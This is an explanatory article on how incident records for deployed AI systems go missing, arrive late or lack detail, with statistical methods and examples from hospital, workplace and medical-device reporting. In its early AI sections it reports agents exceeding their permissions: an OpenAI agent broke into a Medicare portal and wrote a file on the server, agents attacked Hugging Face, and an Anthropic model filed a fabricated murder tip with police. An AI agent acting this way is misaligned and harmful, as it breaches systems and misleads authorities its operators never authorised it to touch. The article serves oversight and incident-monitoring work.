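# Completeness and retention of incident records for deployed AI systems

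## What an incident record is and how records go missing

An incident is an event in which a product or an AI system caused harm or broke a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Aviation, healthcare, rail and nuclear power have well-established systems for reporting incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares nine such industries for lessons that could apply to AI. Engineers and regulators use incident records to trace causes, notice new hazards and check whether a safety measure works. How far they can rely on the records depends on completeness, which is the share of all incidents that a given set of records includes. Undercounting is any shortfall in completeness, whatever the cause.

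Much of the current concern is with frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the most capable foundation models, which are general-purpose models that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can be used in many applications. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. Deployment means putting a model to use, whether in a public product, another firm's software or the developer's internal tasks. A deployer is an organisation that uses another company's AI system in its own work or product. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes agents as AI systems that accomplish tasks "by autonomously interacting with the world". Agents browse websites, run code and write files, so they can leave effects on machines whose owners never chose to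 use an agent.

### Log, report and file

Early on 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally on a task about medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's security team had documented the event by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs, and on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. This timeline comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on papers that the government tabled in parliament. The agency's own systems had not detected the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised an investigation into why, and complained about OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*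 (2026).

Anyone reconstructing that morning three months later depends on three kinds of record. A log is a time-stamped record that a system makes automatically while it runs, whether or not anything goes wrong. For an agent, the most useful log is the agent trajectory, the full sequence of its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs on one task. An incident report is the notice that someone sends to an authority or database about one incident. An incident file is the evidence, analysis and correspondence that an organisation keeps about one incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's stored agent runs were logs, and its security team's write-up in August belonged to an incident file. Services Australia started its own file on 11 September, when its staff found the email. Almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages eventually reached parliament.

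The email itself is harder to classify. It described what the model had reached, stated that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop, reserves "incident reporting" for formal notification to a designated government body. By that definition, OpenAI had warned an affected party that happened to be a government agency, but had not yet reported to any regulator.

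Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report give the exact model and system version, the tools the agent could use and a redacted version of the relevant logs. For investigators, they propose that the company by default store complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, with timestamps and anonymised user and session identifiers, and keep a history of changes to the system. Even complete logs can omit relevant information. For example, when an agent works in a web browser, the stored snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Reasoning traces help, but Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions.

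No single party holds all of this. The table shows the usual division, though contracts and technical arrangements change it from case to case.

| Party | Logs | Incident reports | Incident file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Agent trajectories and model versions, for models it runs itself | Sends them | Its own investigation |
| Deployer | Accounts, permissions and databases that the agent used | Sends them, or alerts the developer | Its own investigation |
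| Cloud host | Network and access records of the machines it rents out | Seldom involved unless a customer asks | Support correspondence |
| Affected party | Server, database and mail records of what arrived | May send one; may receive a warning | Its own investigation, once it knows |
| Authority | Usually none | Receives and stores them | Whatever it collects if it investigates |

The affected party's logs deserve more weight than they tend to get. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues that a vendor can see what its agent attempted, but only the organisation receiving the agent's calls can see what they did. He has a commercial interest in such monitoring, but a second case from 2026 supports his point. On 18 July, an Anthropic model submitted a fabricated tip about an unsolved murder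 to a Philadelphia police website. Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia* reports that after Anthropic told the police in October, they found the original submission in the website's records and the matching email in a spam folder. The police therefore had evidence of the submission that did not depend on Anthropic's account.

### The steps from event to usable record

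For an investigator to have a usable record of an incident, a system has to capture a trace of it, someone has to detect it, and someone has to recognise it as reportable. Someone must then send a report that arrives in time and contains what the investigator needs, and the underlying evidence must still exist.

The trace matters more for AI than for most software because an AI system may behave differently when someone repeats the same task, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop noted this difficulty and also warned that ordinary network and identity monitoring may miss unauthorised agent actions. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI and may update its log-management guidance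 as a result. NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for further guidance on monitoring deployed systems, including incident monitoring.

Detection delay is the time between an incident and its discovery by the organisation responsible. It was at most 54 days for OpenAI in the Medicare case and 72 days for Anthropic in the Philadelphia case. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police had known nothing of it until then.

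Whether an event is recognized as an incident depends on the definition used, and Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The Philadelphia tip shows how an event can count as an incident under one definition but not another. Anthropic had forbidden its model to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but its instructions did not rule out form submissions, so a reviewer who looked only for broken instructions might have missed the event. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, while the police called the matter serious. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices that define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that the agencies treat an action as instructed if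 an attacker induced it through text planted in the agent's inputs. Two events with identical damage can therefore belong to different categories, and staff may need to know the cause to classify them.

A report that has been sent may still not be seen in time. OpenAI's email went to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

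Even an incident report filed promptly can contain little information, because users and outside testers may not have access to the logs that would explain the incident. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. The public advisories describe what happened but omit the material that would show why the assistant complied. An investigator would need the activity logs, the reasoning traces and the change history of the defences to judge the fix.

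Evidence can also be lost when organisations delete old logs. OpenAI's notice reached Services Australia 83 days after the event, and organisations typically keep such logs for 90 days, according to a TechRadar article.

### Completeness as a product

These steps combine by multiplication. Each step has a probability that an incident passes it, given that it passed all the steps before, and completeness is the product:

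completeness = P(trace) × P(detected | trace) × P(recognised | detected) × P(reported | recognised) × P(in time | reported) × P(adequate | in time) × P(evidence survives | adequate)

The vertical bar means "given", and each condition stands for all the earlier steps, so the formula does not assume that the steps are independent. Counting reports sent, whatever their quality, requires only the first four terms of the product.

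Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 incidents occur and 60% leave an adequate trace. Someone detects 50% of those, staff recognise 40% of the detected incidents as reportable, and companies report 90% of the recognised ones. The last column gives the number of reports if each step in turn were perfect and the other percentages stayed the same.

| Step | Share that passes (invented) | Incidents left | Reports if this step were perfect |
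|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate trace | 60% | 600 | 180 |
| Detection | 50% | 300 | 216 |
| Recognition | 40% | 120 | 270 |
| Reporting | 90% | 108 | 120 |

Companies report 108 of the 1,000 incidents, so completeness is 10.8%. An inspector who checks whether companies report what they recognise as reportable would find 90% compliance and might be satisfied, even though 892 incidents are missing. Companies withheld only 12 of those. Perfect compliance at the last step would raise the total from 108 to 120. Perfect recognition would raise it to 270, and perfect detection and recognition together would raise it to 540. Improving the step with the lowest pass rate brings the largest gain, so penalties for withheld reports do little while companies fail to detect or recognise most incidents. Real gains would probably be smaller, since better detection tends to bring up minor and ambiguous events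 that staff are less likely to recognise as reportable.

The product applies to a single route into the record, but an incident may have several. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91% reached the reporting systems of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Employees of the agency's air traffic organisation supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that others had also sent. Extra routes help most when different people notice different incidents. Statisticians can also use the overlap between these people's lists to estimate how many incidents nobody reported. In the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, the affected party could in principle have provided a second route, but neither had noticed anything.

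### Passive and active surveillance

Passive surveillance means waiting for others to send reports. The US system for adverse reactions to vaccines works this way, and so do the main public databases of AI incidents, which rely on volunteers' submissions and news coverage. Bommasani and colleagues say that this approach costs an agency comparatively little, because others do the monitoring, and that it can bring in reports of harms that regulators had not thought to list. They also cite evidence that compliance is low in some fields, including vaccine reactions, even where reporting is mandatory, and they add that an organisation can report accurately only if it can monitor for the event.

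Active surveillance means searching routine records for incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in a review of past model activity, which it started after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Passive surveillance would have missed the intrusion at least until someone at Services Australia came across the test file.

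An active search can also miss incidents, because it covers only existing logs and the kinds of event that the searchers thought to look for. When a developer searches its own logs, outsiders have to trust its choice of criteria. A developer also cannot search the logs of a model that other people have downloaded and run on their own machines.

### Counts and rates

Between July and October 2026, four frontier developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions during training or evaluation, according to a TechRadar article whose author's own tally exceeds 80. To turn either count into a rate, it must be divided by a denominator that measures how much opportunity there was for incidents, such as hours of use, sessions or devices in service. In an invented example, one assistant draws 40 incident reports over 10 million sessions and another draws 10 over 1 million. The first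 has four times as many reports but a lower rate, at 4 per million sessions compared with 10 for the second.

For AI systems, the denominators are mostly private. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies that host models could publish numbers of downloads, queries or users. They note that major developers scored 15% on average for openness about downstream impact in a 2024 transparency index, their lowest score in any area. Hours of operation or numbers of tool calls may be fairer measures than sessions, because one agent session may last a few seconds and another several days.

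Even with a good denominator, the numerator is incomplete, so the reported rate equals the true rate multiplied by completeness. In the invented example, perfect detection would double the reports from 108 to 216 even though the number of incidents stayed at 1,000. A regulator who saw only the reports could not tell whether detection had improved or the system had become twice as dangerous.

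## How undercounting is measured

To tell a change in reporting from a change in danger, researchers have to estimate how many incidents go unreported, which requires a second source of information about the same incidents. In medicine and workplace safety, researchers compare reports with a fuller source, search routine records for unreported incidents, or use the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many incidents are on neither.

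### Comparison with a fuller source

The simplest way to measure undercounting is to take a source that should contain nearly every incident of some kind and check how many of those incidents were also reported. For side effects of medicines, the fuller source is often a group of patients whom researchers or hospitals monitored closely, and the reports are those that doctors and others chose to send to a drug-safety authority.

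In 2006 Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of side-effect reporting from 12 countries. According to the summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, these studies gave 43 estimates of the share of detected side effects that went unreported. The median was 94%, which means completeness of 6%, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%. It would be unwise for a regulator to correct for undercounting by multiplying the number of reports by a single figure based on the median, because the multiplier is about 17 at the median but below 6 at 82% and 50 at 98%.

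Even for specific pairs of a drug and a serious reaction, the median under-reporting rate was 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin detaches. Canada had 674 episodes over six years, and its national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them.

Researchers who cannot match individual cases can estimate the undercount by comparing rates, provided that the groups of patients are similar. For two eye medicines, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, calculated the number of voluntary reports per daily dose sold and the number of side effects per dose used in an active surveillance study.

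Where possible, matching individual cases is safer than comparing totals, because two lists can be the same size and still contain different cases. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) cites a comparison of two Norwegian registers with similar totals of tuberculosis deaths. Matching the cases showed that about a third of the deaths were missing from the mortality register and about a third of its entries did not belong there.

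The measured undercount can vary greatly depending on which records are used for comparison. Since 2015, Michigan employers have had to tell the state's workplace-safety regulator within 24 hours about almost every work injury that puts an employee in hospital overnight. Hospitals separately send the state their own records of these patients. In *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*, Reilly, Wang and Rosenman (2022) matched the two sources for 2016 to 2018 by name, company, date and type of injury. They first removed 257 employer reports that did not qualify, such as heart attacks and visits without an overnight stay. Employers had reported 1,260 workers and hospitals 2,238, with 611 in both sources.

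Hospital records identified 2,238 cases, of which employers reported 611, or 27%. Employers also reported 649 workers who were missing from the hospital records, which brings the total to 2,887 known cases, of which employers reported 43.6%. Because the hospital records were incomplete too, 2,887 is a minimum, and employers' compliance was at most 43.6%.

### Review of routine records

Where no fuller list exists, researchers can make one from records that an organisation keeps for other purposes. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, did this for 795 adult patients at three US hospitals with well-established safety programmes. With the Global Trigger Tool, trained reviewers search patients' charts for triggers, such as an antidote, an abnormal laboratory result or an order to stop a medicine. When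 they find one, they check whether the patient came to harm, and a physician confirms their findings.

In a study by Classen and colleagues, chart review found 354 incidents of harm, software that screens hospital discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems contained 4. These counts add up to exactly the study's total of 393, so either no incident was found by more than one method, or each was counted under only one. In the second case, staff may have reported more than 4. A more thorough review at one hospital, which drew on patients' whole health histories, gave similar results. Chart review had identified 94.9% of the patients who came to harm there, the discharge codes 5.8%, and voluntary reports none. The institute that developed the chart review tool paid for part of the study, and all the researchers had ties to it.

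*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services, covers a national random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. All were insured through Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for older people. After a first screening, physicians examined the records of 420 cases and identified 302 incidents of harm. The office then asked each hospital whether its incident reporting system had captured the incident. Hospitals answered for 293 incidents, and their systems had captured 40 of them, or 14%. The true share may be somewhat higher, because two years had passed and hospitals may have failed to find some reports or preferred not to release them.

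All 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system, but the systems captured only 14% of the incidents in the sample. Administrators judged that staff had not recognized 62% of the incidents as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious error or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. Reporting all of those would have raised the captured share only to 38%, so failure to recognize incidents as reportable was a larger obstacle than unwillingness to report them. Staff reported every fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 incidents involving catheters.

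HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 94 of 266 incidents and missed 49%, and inspectors could not classify the remaining 16%. The captured share therefore lies between about 35% and 51%. This range is not comparable with the earlier 14%, because the inspectors now also counted incidents that hospitals had found through other surveillance, chiefly chart review and real-time monitoring of patients.

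Even captured incidents seldom reached an authority. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 externally, but they reported 5, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. For the 2008 patients, HHS OIG's *Few adverse events in hospitals were reported* estimates that 12% of incidents met state reporting requirements and that hospitals reported 1%. Most of the reportable incidents that never reached a state were also missing from the hospital's own system.

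Chart review also misses some harm, since reviewers can find only what someone wrote down. Classen and colleagues note that researchers who watch care directly find still more harm. Completeness estimates based on charts are therefore likely to be too high.

### Estimating the total from two lists

When both sources are incomplete, as in Michigan, their overlap can still show roughly how much is missing. Gjertsen and colleagues trace this technique, called capture-recapture, to Carl Georg Johannes Petersen, who estimated the number of plaice in a Danish fjord in the 1890s. A biologist marks one catch of fish, releases them and later makes a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population.

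For incidents, an entry on list A takes the place of the mark. Let n1 be the number of incidents on list A, n2 the number on list B, m the number on both, and N the unknown total. If the lists are independent, A should contain the same share of B's incidents as it contains of all incidents:

m / n2 = n1 / N, and therefore N = n1 × n2 / m

Take two invented lists of 200 and 150 incidents that share 30.

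| | On list B | Not on list B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On list A | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Not on list A | 120 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 150 | unknown | N |

List A contains 30 of the 150 incidents on list B, or 20%. If list A also contains 20% of all incidents, its 200 entries imply a total of 1,000.

This simple formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small, and it breaks down when there is no overlap, because it then divides by zero. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a corrected form:

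N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (201 × 151) / 31 − 1 ≈ 978

Together the lists hold 200 + 150 − 30 = 320 different incidents, or 33% of the estimated 978, which leaves about 658 on neither list. The variance of the estimate due to chance alone is approximately (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)], which gives a standard error of about 142 and a rough 95% interval from 700 to 1,256.

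Chapman's formula gives an estimate of about 4,612 hospitalised workers in Michigan, well above the 2,887 known cases. On that estimate, employers' 1,260 reports cover 27% of the total. This necessarily matches the share of cases in the hospital records that employers reported, because the method treats those records as a fair sample of all cases.

Gjertsen and colleagues tested the method on deaths from work injuries in Norway between 2000 and 2003. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the national mortality register 141, with 98 on both, so the simple formula gives 246. When the researchers added a public compensation register and an insurers' register, they could also identify 246 deaths by name. This agreement is not conclusive, because four registers can also miss deaths, and pairing the inspectorate's list with the compensation register gave an estimate of 265. By either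 estimate, the inspectorate had recorded between 64% and 70% of the deaths, although employers had a legal duty to report them.

Researchers have also checked the injury records that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires US employers to keep. An annual government survey collects data from these records. *Analyzing Workers’ Compensation Claims and Payments* cites a study that linked individual cases in the survey to workers' compensation claims in six states. The survey missed almost 340,000 injuries that caused lost work time, and the compensation systems missed over 180,000. An estimated 69,000 were in neither source.

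*Under-recording of work-related injuries and illnesses* (Fagan and Hodgson, 2017) describes a programme in which OSHA inspected employers' records directly between 2009 and 2012. Inspectors found violations at about half of the employers, according to Reilly and colleagues. This is a proportion of employers rather than injuries, so it does not measure how complete the records were.

### When the overlap misleads

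The two-list estimate depends on four assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same kind of incident, in the same place and period, and every entry is genuine.
- Whoever compares the lists recognises every incident that is on both.
- An incident's presence on one list does not change its chance of being on the other.
- On at least one of the lists, every incident has the same chance of appearing.

If two reports describe the same event so differently that nobody matches them, the overlap looks too small and the estimate comes out too high. In the invented example, missing 10 of the 30 shared incidents would raise the estimate from 978 to 1,444. The Norwegian researchers could match people by national identification number, but incident reports often lack a shared identifier.

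The opposite error, an estimate that is too low, occurs when one list copies entries from the other. Suppose that 1,000 incidents occurred and list A holds 200 of them. The compilers of list B copy 75 entries from A and find another 75 independently, 15 of which are also on A. The overlap is then 90, and Chapman's formula gives a total of 333. Together the lists hold 260 different incidents, so they appear to cover 78% of the total when they cover 26%.

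Lists can also depend on each other without any copying. Suppose both lists are compiled only from news stories, and the press covered 400 of the 1,000 incidents. If list A holds 200 of those 400 and list B independently holds 150, about 75 will be on both, and the formula gives 398. This is a good estimate of how many incidents reached the press. The other 600 had no chance of appearing on either list, so the overlap contains no information about them. Estimates based on public AI incident databases could have this error, because those databases draw heavily on news coverage.

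The Michigan estimate may have a milder form of this problem. The hospital system found most of its cases by looking for patients whose expected payer was workers' compensation. An employer who discourages compensation claims may also fail to notify the regulator, in which case the injury would be missing from both sources and the true total would be above 4,612. The formula overestimates when lists overlap too little, for example if each set of compilers skips incidents that the other has already covered.

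Researchers can reduce these errors by making separate estimates for groups of similar incidents. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* (Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) compares injuries that employers reported to a national register with those that employees reported directly to an insurer. The register held 70,063 injuries and the insurer's records held 44,075, with 31,189 on both lists. The paper estimates that 18.1% of injuries that led to no hospital or specialist care were on neither list, compared with 8.9% of those that led to an outpatient visit and 3.4% of those that led to a hospital stay. Serious injuries were more likely to be on both lists, so pooling them with minor ones would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The estimated share on neither list was also higher for workers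 in precarious jobs (22.6%) than for those in secure ones (15.0%).

A third list also lets researchers estimate how strongly the lists in each pair depend on each other. Gjertsen and colleagues fitted models with and without such dependence to three of the Norwegian registers. Their three-list estimate was 251 deaths, close to the estimates from pairs. However, adding more lists cannot reveal incidents that all of them miss for the same reason.

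Even serious incidents can go unreported, despite what the Swedish results might suggest. In the 2012 HHS OIG sample, hospital staff had reported 2 of the 18 incidents that killed or permanently disabled a patient. One likely reason for the difference is that severity improves completeness only where people can tell what caused the harm. An injured worker usually knows that the injury happened at work and may have a claim to compensation, but hospital staff can mistake a fatal infection or bleed for a complication of the patient's illness.

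### Why counts rise

The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × completeness

The table shows an invented medicine for which reports double from one year to the next, with three possible explanations.

| | Doses | Incidents per million doses | Completeness | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 million | 100 | 10% | 100 |
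| Year 2, more use | 20 million | 100 | 10% | 200 |
| Year 2, more harm per dose | 10 million | 200 | 10% | 200 |
| Year 2, better reporting | 10 million | 100 | 20% | 200 |

In Ghana, reports of drug side effects rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018 (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*). Dividing by population does not show whether people took more medicines, suffered more harm from them or reported more of it. Dividing by prescriptions instead can rule out the first explanation. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites US data in which serious side-effect reports grew 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. Growth in prescriptions cannot account for the whole rise, but either harm or reporting could have increased. The US database of medical device reports has the same ambiguity.

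Separating changes in harm from changes in reporting requires measuring completeness repeatedly by the same method. Michigan offers a partial example. Between 2016 and 2018, the number of hospitalisations reported by employers rose by 31%, from 370 to 484. Known hospitalisations rose by 22%, from 880 to 1,075, while the share that employers reported rose from 42.0% to 45.0%, a relative increase of 7%. Most of the rise in reports therefore came from additional known cases, and Reilly and colleagues found that the change in the share reported was not statistically significant. But the number of known cases itself depends on how well employers and hospitals report. Without the number of hours worked, these figures also cannot show whether work became more dangerous.

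A change in reporting rules can raise the number of reports without any change in safety. Before September 2015, Michigan employers had to report hospitalisations only when a single incident put three or more employees in hospital. The new rule would have increased reports even if workplaces had been just as safe as before. Analysts therefore need to know when definitions, reporting duties and detection methods changed, and to count incidents under one definition throughout. Better reporting also tends to add minor incidents, so if minor reports rise while deaths per unit of use stay level, improved reporting is the more likely explanation, though not a certain one.

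*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies similar corrections to AI incidents. It uses miles driven as the denominator for autonomous vehicles and internet search trends as a measure of public attention to deepfakes. It also adjusts for the delay between an incident and its report, which averaged 170 days in the vehicle data. With delays that long, counting by report date puts many incidents in the wrong period, while counting by occurrence date makes recent months look safer than they were. The paper concludes that even with these corrections, statistical models alone are inadequate for determining risk. It proposes that expert panels use the adjusted data to judge whether a type of incident is rare, spreading or established.

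## Missing, late and empty reports about medical devices

Since December 1984, US manufacturers of medical devices have had to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA publishes these reports in a database, so researchers can check when they arrived and what they contain. Evidence on unreported incidents comes mainly from hospitals.

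### Who must report, and when

Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the reporting duties. Manufacturers have 30 calendar days to report after becoming aware of information that "reasonably suggests" a reportable event (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*). An event is reportable if a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or if it malfunctioned and the malfunction would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it recurred in that device or a similar one.

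The malfunction rule makes some near misses reportable. Suppose an infusion pump stops without warning and a nurse notices before the patient is harmed. The manufacturer must still report the failure if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

Manufacturers must investigate each event, evaluate its cause and try to obtain missing details, for instance by contacting the hospital or testing the device. If a report is still incomplete, the manufacturer must explain why and describe how it tried to get the missing information. A manufacturer that is still investigating on day 30 must file what it has. Manufacturers put anything they learn later in a supplemental report.

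Manufacturers have only 5 working days to report an event if the FDA has designated that type of event for faster reporting, or if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Importers have their own duties, as do "user facilities", which include hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient centres, but not physicians' offices. The table is based on FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

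| Who reports | Deaths | Serious injuries | Malfunctions likely to cause either if repeated | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days for urgent events |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer only | 30 calendar days |
| User facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty | 10 working days |

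Hospital staff are often the first to see a device fail, but if nobody is seriously hurt, the hospital has no duty to report the failure. The manufacturer's duty begins only when it learns of the failure. Clinicians and patients may report to the FDA voluntarily.

The public database is MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers submit more than 95% of its reports (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). Its completeness therefore depends mostly on what hospitals tell manufacturers and how manufacturers handle that information.

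### Reports that never reach the FDA

The best-known estimate of missing reports comes from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) surveyed a nationally representative sample of community hospitals about the most significant problems they had in 1984 with each of 10 types of device. The hospitals described nearly 1,200 problems, 99% of which had not reached the FDA. About 9% had injured someone, and 37% could have caused serious injury or death.

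Much of the information never left the hospitals. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1987), testimony given the following year, reported that staff had told manufacturers about only 51% of the problems. Even when a patient was hurt, hospitals contacted an outside organisation in fewer than half of the cases. Most of their contacts with outside organisations were oral. More than half of the health professionals surveyed did not know that the FDA had a reporting system.

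The 99% figure describes the year before manufacturers had a duty to report, and it covers problems of every severity, including many that would not be reportable today. GAO accepted that the FDA did not need to hear about every problem, but considered missing 99% of them too much for any surveillance system. It expected the new duty to bring only a slight improvement, because manufacturers cannot report what hospitals do not tell them. Even if manufacturers had passed on everything they heard in 1984, the FDA would still have missed about half of the problems.

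GAO (1989) found that only about 25% of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report did so in any given year after 1985. GAO could not calculate a compliance rate from this figure because manufacturers that sent no reports might have had nothing to report or might have ignored the rule.

Congress extended the reporting duty to hospitals in 1990. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) compared the deaths that manufacturers reported with those that hospitals and other user facilities reported. It found that between fiscal years 1992 and 1995 the facilities had not reported about 5,000 device-related deaths that the law may have required them to report. The FDA knew of these deaths only because manufacturers had reported them. The figure excludes deaths that neither manufacturers nor facilities reported.

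The FDA also struggled to keep up with the reports it did receive. Manufacturers sent almost four times as many in fiscal years 1991 to 1994 as in the four years before. The agency gave priority to reports of deaths and serious injuries, and left almost 50,000 malfunction reports waiting for nearly two years. GAO called malfunction reports essential for finding serious problems before they kill or injure someone, and a delay that long makes this much harder.

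More recent surveys suggest that many health workers still do not report harmful events involving devices. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pools international studies of health professionals. About 45% of them had encountered such an event, and about 17% had reported one. If the two groups of respondents are comparable, fewer than four in ten of those who had encountered an event had ever reported one. Results varied widely between the studies. The studies count people rather than events, so they do not measure how completely events are reported.

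### Late reports

To measure delay, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, took every initial report that manufacturers sent to MAUDE between 1 September 2019 and 31 December 2022. For each report they calculated the time between the date on which the manufacturer said it had been notified of the event and the date on which the FDA received the report. The 4,432,548 reports came from 3,028 manufacturers and concerned 13,587 deaths, 1,552,268 injuries and 2,866,693 malfunctions. BMJ Group, which publishes the journal in which the study appeared, gives the results:

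| Time from notification to the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The study found that 600,497 reports were certainly late. The timing of another 685,094 cannot be determined, and some of these carried dates implying that the FDA heard of the event before the manufacturer did. News coverage often described the two groups together, more than 1.2 million reports or nearly 30% of the total, as late. The study described them more carefully as "not demonstrably submitted to the FDA within the regulatory deadline", in a passage that Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory* (2025) quotes. The true share of late reports lies between 13.5%, if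 every report with undetermined timing was on time, and 29.0%, if every one was late. Among reports with valid dates, it was 16.0%.

Two-thirds of the late reports arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. Manufacturers were late with 1,004 death reports (7.4%), compared with 12.8% of injury reports and 14.0% of malfunction reports. Delays were more common for higher-risk devices. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those about class III devices, the highest-risk group, were late, compared with 6.9% for class I, the lowest.

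These figures probably understate the problem. They leave out the time between an incident and when the manufacturer was notified, so a patient's injury may be much older than the report time suggests. They also rely on dates that manufacturers supply. MedTech Dive notes that MAUDE does not mark which reports fell under the 5-day limit for urgent events, so a report that was due in 5 days and took 20 would appear to be on time. The figures also omit reports that manufacturers never sent, because the study covers only those received.

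Three manufacturers sent 54.8% of the late reports. Becton Dickinson (BD) accounted for 25.2%, Medtronic for 19.5% and Dentsply for 10.1%. Thirteen devices accounted for about half of the total. Medical Device Network reports that the average late rate per manufacturer was 23.4%, which is higher than the overall rate of 16.0%. If this average gives every manufacturer equal weight, manufacturers with fewer reports tended to be late more often. FDA action against these three manufacturers could therefore prevent about half of the late reports without making the typical manufacturer more punctual.

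Late reports also tended to arrive together. According to Schneider, a single glucose monitor accounted for 7% of them, or roughly 42,000. On-time reports about the monitor arrived steadily during the study period, but the manufacturer sent all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. The FDA could not have used those reports to decide whether a recall was necessary.

### Summaries, empty fields and misfiled deaths

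For years, the FDA's Alternative Summary Reporting programme let manufacturers send millions of notifications as summaries instead of individual reports. The agency ended the programme in 2019 over concerns that summaries could conceal signs of danger, according to UA.News' *In the US, 55% of summary medical device reports were filed late*. Similar exemptions still exist. For example, a separate voluntary programme has let eligible manufacturers send quarterly summaries of malfunctions since August 2018.

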